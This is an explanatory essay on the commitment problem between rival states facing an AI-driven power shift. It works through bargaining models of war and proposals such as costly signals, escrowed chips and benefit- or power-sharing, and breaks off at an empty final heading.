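# Can advanced AI make promises between rival states binding, and could it secure a sharing of AI-derived power?

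## Why rival states cannot simply promise to share power

In international relations, a commitment problem arises when two states would both prefer a deal to a conflict, but the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars, but it also applies to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A state that builds far more capable AI than its rivals might overtake them in wealth and arms within a few years. It could offer to share its gains, and its rivals might accept if they could rely on the offer. But a state that made this promise while it still feared its rivals would have to keep it after that fear was gone.

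Promises between citizens hold partly because courts enforce contracts. No court has the same power over states, so a promise between them needs other support to become a credible commitment, meaning a promise the other side has good reason to believe. A commitment device is anything that makes breaking a promise impossible or damaging to whoever breaks it. Researchers have proposed that AI could supply new commitment devices, such as chips that enforce limits on their own use or AI agents that refuse orders to break a treaty.

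### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon began with the fact that every state that fights a war loses something by fighting. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Each then expects 40 from war (half of 100, less 10), so both do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40. Fearon showed that such a range of bargains exists under very broad conditions, and asked why states sometimes fail to reach one.

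A common explanation for war was anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Kenneth Waltz, who shaped this school of thought, wrote in 1959 that war occurs because nothing prevents it. Fearon found this incomplete because anarchy explains why states are free to fight, but not why they do so when they are equally free to accept a less destructive bargain. He concluded that only two mechanisms convincingly explain war between rational states.

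One obstacle is private information. Leaders know more than their rivals about their own forces and willingness to fight, and they have a reason to exaggerate both, because a state that looks stronger gets better terms. In Fearon's model, one state makes a demand without knowing how costly the other would find a war. A larger demand gains more if the other side accepts it but is more likely to lead to war, and the best choice usually carries some risk. Letting the second state announce its costs before the demand changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, because a weak state would make the same announcement as a strong one.

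AI development involves plenty of information of this kind. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) from the American research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), when states must guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Kreps therefore thinks that a faster, more transparent race might be safer than a slow, murky one. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection, because he expects speed to push companies and states into cutting corners on safety.

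Better information would not prevent every war, however. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, noted that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew a lot about each other. He also pointed to the British government, which was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s but had become more willing to fight by 1939 as it learned more about them. Cases like these led Powell to the other mechanism, the commitment problem.

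### A two-year example

In a simple example, a declining state and a rising state dispute a prize worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight this year, the declining state wins with probability 0.7; if they fight next year, it wins with probability 0.1. War costs each side 20, and the winner takes whatever remains of the prize. Each year the rising state proposes terms, and the declining state can accept them or fight.

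War now gives the declining state an expected 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120, and the rising state 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40. If they keep the peace, the rising state can offer its rival this year's whole prize of 100. Next year it will have no need to offer anything, because the declining state would then expect 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 from a war and could not credibly threaten one. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining state, less than the 120 it expects from war now, so it attacks.

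Both states are worse off as a result. If the rising state could bind itself to hand over 40 next year, the declining state would get 140 and the rising state 60, which is better than war for both. The same is true of any binding promise between 20 and 60. The rising state would gladly make such a promise, but its rival has no reason to believe it.

The war in the example is caused by a power shift, a change in relative strength that lets the growing side demand more later than it can today. It happens even though the two states understand each other perfectly and neither is unusually greedy. The declining state need not expect an attack. In Fearon's words, it fights "because it fears the peace it will have to accept". He saw this motive in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nothing would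 have held it to that promise once it was stronger. This fear made German leaders readier to risk war, but Fearon did not think it caused the war alone, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

The result depends partly on who sets the terms. Powell avoids having to assume this by asking how much a rising state could ever credibly offer. In the example, it could fight next year and expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70, so it will never give up more than 30. A declining state that bargained well might get all 30, and since it needs only 20, peace would survive. If the cost of war is halved to 10 for each side, war now is worth 130 to the declining state. The rising state can then expect 80 from fighting next year, so the most it can credibly offer falls to 20. That makes peace worth at most 120 to the declining state, so war follows no matter who sets the terms.

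Powell's general condition for this breakdown is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ is what the rising state can secure by fighting, M₂ is what the declining state can secure by fighting, B is the total value of what they are dividing, and δ is the weight they give to the next period. The left side measures the power shift, and the right side measures what peace saves. In the example, the shift is 30 whether war costs each side 20 or 10, but peace saves 40 in the first case and only 20 in the second.

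Powell also applied the condition to a contest with no end date, in which the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a fixed fraction d of the prize. If both states are patient, the declining state attacks when the shift in its rival's chance of winning exceeds d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. This is reassuring for states with nuclear weapons, but it assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one now. If the rising state could one day disarm its rival with little destruction, the declining state would expect to end up with nothing, and it might prefer even a terrible war today.

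### Handing over strength instead of promises

One solution, Fearon noted, is for the rising state to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. It may gain by doing so because it avoids an attack. European powers once had a similar practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too.

The same logic separates two kinds of offer that a leader in AI might make. Benefit-sharing means giving other states money, services or products that come from AI. Power-sharing means giving them capabilities or control rights that make them significantly stronger. A promise of 40 next year is benefit-sharing, and the rising state can stop paying. Suppose instead that it strengthens its rival this year, raising the rival's chance of winning a war next year from 0.1 to 0.5. The rival could then expect 30 from fighting next year, so the rising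 state would have to offer at least that much to keep the peace. Together with most of this year's prize, that 30 makes peace better than war for both states, and no one has to trust a promise about next year's payment. A promise to strengthen the rival next year would fail as a promise of money does, because the rising state could break it.

Sharing power poses a particular problem because the recipient can use its new strength to demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for further concessions. Fearon thinks both sides wished to avoid the war that followed. He later found that states can avoid this kind of war if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes from a concession, such as a mountain pass, that shifts the balance all at once. Powell showed that if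 war destroys a set share of the prize, this shift must be fairly large to cause a war.

A state that leads in AI could share some of what it has gradually, but not all of it. It can hand over compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run AI, a little at a time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can copy, run or alter the model. A transfer of weights is therefore closer to the mountain pass, since the giver cannot reliably take them back.

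### The dispute over decisive advantage

The severity of the commitment problem depends on how far AI can shift power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list the main ways people have proposed that it could do so: new weapons, devastating cyberattacks, and unusually skilful influence operations. A small lead might also grow if capable AI helps its owner build better AI. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position.

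Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something like this. He considers it plausible that a lead of months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents (*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what would have to be true for him to be right about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Military capability would have to increase suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. The AI would also have to undermine nuclear retaliation. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), it might do so, for example, by making it much easier to find an enemy's warheads, missiles and submarines.

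*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast with the Cold War into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it fails, and I the cost of attempting it. The strike is worth attempting only if the prize exceeds

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

With D at 1,000 and I at 10, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize of 1,020, and one with a one-in-ten chance needs 9,100. States that can retaliate therefore have good reason to wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, the state that comes second cannot retaliate and ends with almost nothing, so waiting does not make it safer. That conclusion depends on the premise that the leader dominates completely, which the sceptics reject.

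One of them, Fearon, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI would end nuclear deterrence only if it allowed a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence, and he expects neither. A disarming strike would require finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody can rehearse, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can add decoys, choose routes at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Against a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small bombs into the other country or send them by sea.

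Fearon also doubts that wealth from AI would give a state much control over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can prevail over the side with more tanks. Patell and Guest also find it far from clear that a state could gain a decisive advantage, because it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence.

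The sceptical case is weakest on timing, because Fearon relies on countermeasures, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) stresses how slowly these can arrive. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI sped up science enough, an adversary might find weaknesses faster than the navy could remove them. Fearon would reply that an attacker also has to turn ideas into factories, weapons and trained crews. That is a fair point, though a cyberattack requires less manufacturing than a fleet. His argument is most persuasive for a state that already has several well-hidden ways to retaliate, and less so for one that would have to build them after the danger appeared.

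### Would a rival attack first?

A state might start a preventive war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage that was never possible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. Brundage warns that a state that thought its deterrent was about to fail might feel compelled to strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, when a false belief would do the most harm.

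Katzke and Futerman think that a state that believed its rival was close to a decisive advantage might bomb or hack the rival's data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war small. They see few ways for the leading state to avoid this risk: its rivals would have to overlook the project's importance, fail to detect it, or believe that they could still win the race. The first may be partly true of China. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American policy institute IAPS, reports that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. It also predicts that Chinese intelligence will follow American progress closely, so the doubt may not last if the models keep improving.

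The RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less worried about preventive war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they examined three scenarios in which pressure towards it might build and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. In that case, the leading state is in relative decline because its rival is catching up, and it is the follower that cannot make a believable promise. Proposals that bind only the leader would not solve this problem.

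No one has data on any of this, so the estimates are inferred from nuclear history and earlier power shifts. Fearon's case against a sudden, complete victory seems to me stronger than the case for one, but the commitment problem remains even if he is right. A power shift too small to defeat a nuclear state could still change which state prevails in disputes over trade or territory, and fear of a larger shift could be enough to wreck a deal.

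### What a proposal has to show

Any plan to limit or share AI-derived power has to address three questions, and the two-year example shows why each matters.

The rising state's good intentions do little to secure its promise, because it gains by breaking its word whatever it intended at first. Something else has to make breaking the promise impossible or against its interest. This could be a costly signal, assets in escrow (a third party holds them, and the owner forfeits them by breaking its promise), strength that the other side keeps, or an AI enforcer that neither side can overrule.

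Experts disagree about how hard it would be for states to verify that their rivals are keeping an agreement on AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often the same in practice, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be separate from ordinary commercial AI, and note that verification has worked best where such a separation exists. Each view could be right for a different kind of agreement, since counting large data centres is much easier than learning what a particular model will do.

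**Does the promise survive a power shift?** A device that works between equals can fail once one of them pulls ahead. Trade sanctions, for instance, do little to deter a state that no longer needs the trade, and a state with a large enough lead might seize the escrow or replace the chips. A proposal can meet this test if its device keeps working after the balance has changed, or if it keeps the balance from changing too far, as when the rising state in the example strengthens its rival before gaining its own advantage.

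## A leading state's promise not to use its advantage

The smallest promise a leading state could make is that it will not destroy its rivals. Patell and Guest asked how the United States could make that promise believable before it gained very powerful AI. Under the policy they call restraint, the United States could keep a decisive strategic advantage and the wealth that came with it, but it would not use that advantage to threaten another state's survival, which they call trampling. It would not have to share its AI or develop it more slowly. Its rivals would stay weaker and would depend on the promise for their safety.

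American companies, rather than the government, are building the country's most capable AI. Patell and Guest argue that a government promise could still matter, because the government can buy what the companies make and may work more closely with them in future. Rivals may also see no difference between the companies and the government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as a sign of American state power.

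### Four ways to pay for a promise

A state can make the same promise whether or not it means to keep it, so a rival learns little from the promise alone. A costly signal backs the promise with some loss to the state. Fearon described two kinds of costly signal in 1997, and Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, showed that there are two more. The four kinds differ in when the state bears the loss and in whether the loss depends on what it does afterwards.

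| | Same cost whatever the state does later | Cost depends on whether the state keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost, such as burning money | Reducible cost, such as a deposit that the state recovers by keeping its promise |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Tied hands, such as a public vow that would disgrace a leader who broke it |

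Real signals often mix these kinds of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory to show it will defend that ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek's example of a reducible cost is bomb shelters. A government pays for them now and recovers part of the expense if war comes, because fewer of its people die. This makes its threat to fight more believable. Patell and Guest reverse the idea for promises of restraint, so that the state recovers its money by keeping the peace.

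Quek tested all four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that an unnamed country had threatened war over a piece of territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible for every kind of signal, but a cost of 2 did so only for the reducible kind. This is mildly encouraging for deposits, but participants judged threats rather than promises, and the country in the story did not grow stronger after sending its signal.

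Politicians also respond to costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the members thought a state was. The size of the effect varied with each member's outlook on foreign policy. An American signal that reassured one foreign leader might therefore not reassure another.

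### Why an aggressive state would pay too

Patell and Guest use a simple model to find out which signals could work. A leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader sends a signal that reduces its own payoff by m. The rival then either starts a preventive war, which reduces each side's payoff by c, or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Domination is worth V_D to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. It reduces the rival's payoff by V_B, which is more than c, so a rival that was sure the leader was aggressive would attack. If the leader doesn't use its advantage, both sides' payoffs are zero, apart from any reduction from the signal.

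Suppose that a leading state loses 20 if there is a war, that domination is worth 20 to an aggressive leader, and that the signal is a sunk cost. A restrained leader will give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader avoids the same war and also gets the chance to dominate, so it will give up as much as 40. In general, the limit is c for a restrained leader and c + V_D for an aggressive one, where c is the loss from war and V_D is the value of domination. An aggressive leader would match any sacrifice that a restrained leader was willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from the signal.

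Sunk costs can make a threat credible because a state that is ready to fight usually has more to gain from being believed than one that is bluffing. With promises of restraint, an aggressive state has more to gain from being believed than one that intends to keep its word.

Installment costs fail for the same reason, because a leader pays them later but pays the same amount whether or not it dominates. Quek also points out that a state may be able to stop paying, in which case it needs another way to make its promise to pay credible. Nobody could easily force a state with a decisive advantage to keep paying for a base or programme it no longer wanted.

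With tied hands and reducible costs, by contrast, the leader loses m only if it breaks its word. An aggressive leader then gets V_D − m if it dominates and zero if it holds back, so it holds back if m is at least as large as V_D. Both kinds of leader will send this signal to avoid a war, so the rival still cannot tell which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know because neither would attack.

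The rival could learn the leader's intentions only under unusual conditions. The penalty would have to be at least V_D + c, and an aggressive leader would have to prefer immediate war to leaving its advantage unused. It might prefer war if it expected its rival to catch up.

### Growing prizes and changing governments

The requirement that the penalty m be at least V_D, the gain from breaking the promise, leads to what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A state sets the penalty now, but the gain comes later, when AI may have made it enormous. The penalty may also shrink. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, which matters less to a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a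 country that could prosper peacefully might not want to rule as a hated tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. Elections replace leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps most of all when they come within reach of unprecedented power. Let p be the chance that a restrained government has become aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. The rival's expected loss from waiting is pV_B, so it waits only if

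p ≤ c / V_B

Suppose domination by the leading state would be ten times as bad for its rival as war. The rival will then accept at most a one-in-ten chance that a later government breaks the promise and dominates it; above that, it would prefer war. The United States elects a president every four years, so a rival could easily put the chance higher.

Patell and Guest also apply this result to tied hands. But in their model, a penalty larger than V_D would also restrain a government that had turned aggressive. After a change of leaders, such a penalty would fail only if the new leaders valued domination more than the penalty's designers expected, or found a way to remove it. The type shift problem is therefore most serious for signals that work by showing a government's good character, such as appointing officials with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty.

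### Rules the United States could adopt now

No measure available today imposes a large enough penalty. Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker ones, beginning with regular diplomacy. Private assurances are easy to give, but repeated contact lets a rival check whether American intentions are changing and lets American officials find out whether others believe their promises.

AI developers publish model specifications, which describe how they intend their systems to behave. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, for instance in the UN Charter, and developers could write the same principle into these specifications. An American AI system would then refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty, much as an AI agent built to obey treaties would. The government could make violations slower and more visible by creating a public procedure for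 changing the rule, requiring an audit whenever someone removed it, and strictly limiting who could use a version without it.

These steps fall well short of a guarantee. Users still find ways to make AI systems do what their developers forbid, and anyone who holds the model weights can cheaply undo a system's training to refuse. A rival would also have to confirm that the model it inspected was the one in use and that no secret model existed. Even a model that always refused to design weapons could speed up ordinary research that people later turned into weapons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building limits into chips to protect other states' nuclear deterrents, but ordinary research done on those chips could also be turned into weapons later.

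The new weapons that rivals fear most would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's rules for its most closely guarded projects. The Secretary of Defense can currently waive part of the reporting for such a project, so that only a few senior members of the congressional defence and intelligence committees and their staff learn about it. Patell and Guest suggest ending these waivers for weapons derived from AI and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. They acknowledge that new rules might alarm rivals, who could take them as a sign that the weapons were close. Another weakness is that a foreign government cannot watch a classified briefing, so it would have to trust Congress to object visibly enough for outsiders to notice.

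The Pentagon may also have a chance to state a policy. The defence law for 2026 required it to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April of that year. Senior officials are to use the committee to form policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, according to the legal researchers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. Patell and Guest, writing before that deadline, saw an opportunity for the committee to renounce first strikes, meaning surprise attacks meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. But a written policy needs staff to apply it, and in February 2026 the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

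### A test of the war-powers idea

Patell and Guest also propose giving Congress more say over first strikes, so that a president who launched one alone would face greater political consequences. The Constitution requires Congress to approve a formal war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to report such action within 48 hours and to end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. Administrations have avoided the time limit by arguing that an operation did not amount to "hostilities", as Obama's did over Libya in 2011.

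Any new law would need careful wording to cover a first strike with AI-derived weapons. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat that involved service members and lasted more than a week, but such a strike might involve no service members and finish in a day. Covert action leaves another gap, because in "extraordinary circumstances" a president can tell only eight congressional leaders about an operation and can repeatedly renew that restriction. Patell and Guest suggest closing this gap by setting firm deadlines and notifying more committees.

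The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has since shown the limits of a vote in Congress. In June, both chambers directed the president to halt military action, the first time both had done so since the 1973 law passed, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force. This position had some basis, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a measure has legal effect only if it goes to the president for signature or veto.

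In July, the legal scholars Finucane and Bridgeman accused the president of defying Congress (*How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, 2026). In September, the Senate rejected a further war powers resolution by 49 votes to 50 (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*). The Democrats then won both chambers, but according to Anderson, even that did not give them a direct way to end the war (*Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, 2026).

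A foreign government that followed these events would have little reason to rely on Congress to stop a first strike, which could be over before Congress voted. Patell and Guest claim only that a stronger role for Congress would make attacking more politically damaging. The June vote embarrassed the president, but that is a small penalty compared with the gains from a decisive advantage.

### Assets in escrow

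Escrow would allow a much larger penalty, since the deposit could in principle be any size. In the two-year example, the smallest promise that keeps the peace is 20 of next year's prize of 100. The rising state would gain 20 by breaking it, so the deposit must be worth more than 20. With 25 in escrow, the state would lose 5 overall by cheating.

Suppose AI makes next year's prize ten times as large. If the rising state had promised the same one-fifth share, it would gain 200 by breaking its word. A deposit of 25 would no longer deter it, because the state would still be 175 ahead after forfeiting the deposit. It would need to deposit more than 200, over twice this year's entire prize, and it may not own that much when it makes the promise.

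Patell and Guest suggest two remedies. The deposit could grow with the economy, or it could consist of things that AI cannot make plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. A growing deposit brings back the original problem, because the state must keep its promise to add to it even as the state becomes stronger. Artefacts avoid this problem, but a government bent on domination seems unlikely to give up that goal to recover them.

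The parties must also agree on when the state gets its deposit back. If they set a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore consider an asset that could stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner went on using it. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it had little control over, and train and run models on them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

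The value of this deposit might rise as AI became more useful, which would help offset the growing gain from breaking the promise. But a state that had learned to make chips very cheaply could replace the ones it lost. The host would also have physical access to machines running advanced American models, so it might try to steal the weights. The United States would have to find a host independent enough to take the chips if Washington broke its promise, but trustworthy enough not to take them otherwise.

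Alternatively, the United States could get its deposit back a set time after its AI reached an agreed level of capability. This would give its rivals a few years of relative safety to negotiate or catch up.

An aggressive state might also take its deposit back by force. If it has a one-in-five chance of recovering the 25, its expected loss falls to 20, which only equals its gain from cheating. If it has an even chance of recovery, the deposit would have to exceed 40 to deter it. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it saw an attack. The aggressor would then have to strike its rival and the holder at the same moment, which is harder than attacking the rival alone, but a state with a decisive advantage might be able to do it.

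### Weapons that fire only in defence

Escrow penalizes an attack, whereas an active shield is meant to make it impossible. Patell and Guest take this idea from Eric Drexler's 1980s book on nanotechnology. Most weapons that can defend a country can also attack another one. An active shield would use sensors and built-in rules to fire only in response to an attack, so its owner could not use it for a first strike.

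A rival would have to be sure that a weapon was an active shield, that nobody could remove its limits, and that the leading state was not building an ordinary replacement. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since the state could attack with any weapons that remained unrestricted. The electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing nuclear weapons are a limited precedent, because they restrain individuals but the military as a whole can still open them.

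The shield must also correctly detect whether an attack has taken place. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Patell and Guest add that each side would push for criteria it secretly knew how to exploit, which would make the rules hard to negotiate.

A system that follows a simpler rule would be harder to deceive. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, which requires it only to track its location. But a nuclear missile with this limit could not be used to retaliate against that rival either, so its owner would give up part of its deterrent.

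An imperfect missile shield can still be useful, because a rival has less reason to attack early if a first strike would probably fail. But a state with powerful AI could still do great harm without missiles, through cyberattacks or influence operations.

### Automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider automatic degradation, in which a device would lock or destroy some of a state's own assets if it detected that the state had launched a first strike. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. This works like escrow, but without a third party who could be bribed or threatened.

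The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a penalty with a similar structure. If one of the parties reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to decide whether to include a similar way to stop the penalty. A false alarm could be disastrous if the penalty couldn't be stopped, but a state that had gained a decisive advantage might use such a provision to escape punishment.

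The device also gives rivals an incentive to cheat. A rival that faked evidence of an attack could set off automatic degradation, shutting down American data centres, and then attack while they were offline. To keep an active shield locked, by contrast, an enemy must hide a real attack, perhaps by jamming the shield's sensors. Forging a properly authenticated message is usually harder than jamming one, but producing a false radar or seismic reading may be easier than hiding every trace of a real strike. The heavier the penalty, the more certain the United States would want to be that nobody could trigger it falsely.

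The switch would sit on the violator's territory, so the violator could also build new data centres without one. Extending the rule to successor systems is an unsolved problem. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic degradation today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

These difficulties are greatest if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest argue that real governments are much less sure. A rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to gaining one, or that the United States would use it to override others' interests. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would have to hold only until then.

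The earlier figures show how much this could help. A rival that would lose 20 in a war and 200 under domination will wait if it puts the chance of domination at 10 percent or less. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of misuse is no more than 10 percent. If it sees an even chance that such an advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States would get it first, it can tolerate a 40 percent chance of misuse. Modest measures might be enough to convince it that the chance is no higher than that.

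Some evidence suggests that China is in this less anxious position. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest, with no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He would rely more on protecting and dispersing AI facilities and on keeping the ability to retaliate, which would leave each side safer if the other broke its promise.

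Such doubts may fade as AI improves, and American officials may already be dispelling them. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, quotes the US National Security Strategy as saying that AI "will decide the future of military power". A rival that believes this will want stronger guarantees than one that thinks it is hype.

### Is restraint a needless concession?

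Some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence-policy institute, regards American and Chinese goals for the world order as fundamentally at odds. A reader who agrees might conclude that the United States should keep every advantage it can get. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making a very destructive war less likely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war. Patell and Guest admit that a state able to bind itself might face pressure to make further promises, and they leave open how it could limit these to reasonable ones, such as a promise to respect sovereignty.

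The two-year example shows when a concession is worthwhile. If the rising state offers its rival all of this year's prize and makes a binding promise of 20 for next year, it expects 80 in total. Without the promise, it expects 100 if the rival keeps the peace and 40 if the rival attacks. The promise is the better choice if the chance of an attack without it is more than one in three. If war would leave the rising state with a loss of 100 instead of a gain of 40, the threshold falls to one in ten.

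A well-meaning state should lose less by promising not to destroy a rival than by handing over a fifth of its gains from AI, so even a small risk of nuclear war could justify the promise. But Burdette and Demelash judged the risk of preventive war to be low, which makes it hard to justify surrendering control of weapons or data centres. If they are right, the United States has good reason to adopt the less demanding measures now and to develop the more drastic ones only as a precaution.

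## Shared benefits, shared control and a joint laboratory

If a leading state only promised restraint, its rivals would remain weak and dependent on its word. It could also give them a share of what AI produces, or of the control over AI itself. Proposals range from modest payments to a single laboratory run jointly by the United States and China, and they would reassure a rival to very different degrees.

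### From money to control rights

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide what states could share into money from AI, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build them. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, adds a say in decisions and help with national security. The main possibilities run roughly from weakest to strongest:

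| What the leader shares | Example | What the recipient keeps if the sharing stops |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A yearly payment from taxes on AI companies | Whatever it has already received |
| Access to models | Use of a model that runs on the leader's servers | The results of past use |
| Equity | Shares in an AI company | Past dividends, and a legal claim that the company's home state may ignore |
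| Compute | Chips delivered to the recipient's own data centres | The chips, until they wear out or fall behind |
| Model weights | A full copy of an advanced model | The model, if it has enough chips to run it |
| Control rights | A veto over when the most advanced model goes into use | Nothing, unless the veto works physically as well as on paper |

The order is only approximate. A very large payment could strengthen a state more than a small shipment of chips would, and a veto over minor decisions is worth little. The resources also depend on one another. Dennis and colleagues point out that chips are of limited use to a country without the engineers to use them.

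A leader that shares access to a model can closely control what it shares. Justen suggests that the United States could, for example, offer a narrow model built for healthcare or a general model one to three generations behind its best. It could also limit the model's speed, monitor how people use it, and cut off their access at any time. A state that hands over the model's weights loses nearly all of these controls.

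In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, an early plan for sharing money from AI. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of the world's economic output. Making the promise would cost the company little, because the windfall might never come. OpenAI began with a similar rule, which sent returns above a cap to a non-profit organisation, but Dennis and colleagues noted reports that it planned to abandon this structure to attract investors. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) still cites the clause as an example of deliberate sharing, in contrast to benefits that spread through markets.

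A court could hold a company to such a contract, which makes it stronger than a promise between states. But the company's government could change the law to release it from the contract. The company would also be more tempted to escape as its windfall grew, just as a leading state is more tempted to break its word as its power grows.

### When benefits are not enough

Justen considers what the United States could offer China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. Access to American models might make China richer, but the United States could withdraw it once China had given up its own programme. China would then have gained little from a major concession, and its rival would have complete control of a powerful technology. If China foresaw this, it might prefer to attack American data centres first. Justen therefore thinks the United States may have to share power as well as benefits, for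 example by giving China model weights, offensive military technology, or a veto over important decisions about the most advanced AI.

This argument is persuasive because a state that stops its own programme speeds up its relative decline, so an offer that replaces only its lost income leaves it less able to insist on payment later. The argument is weaker for a state that had little chance of building such AI, since it gives up much less by agreeing.

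Justen calls the line between benefits and power blurry. Money is usually a benefit, but a very large payment that the giver cannot take back starts to look like power. In the two-year example, a payment this year would keep the peace if it could buy the declining state enough weapons or chips to raise its chance of winning a war next year from 0.1 to 0.4. The state could then secure the 20 it needs next year by its own strength, because 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20.

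### One laboratory for two rivals

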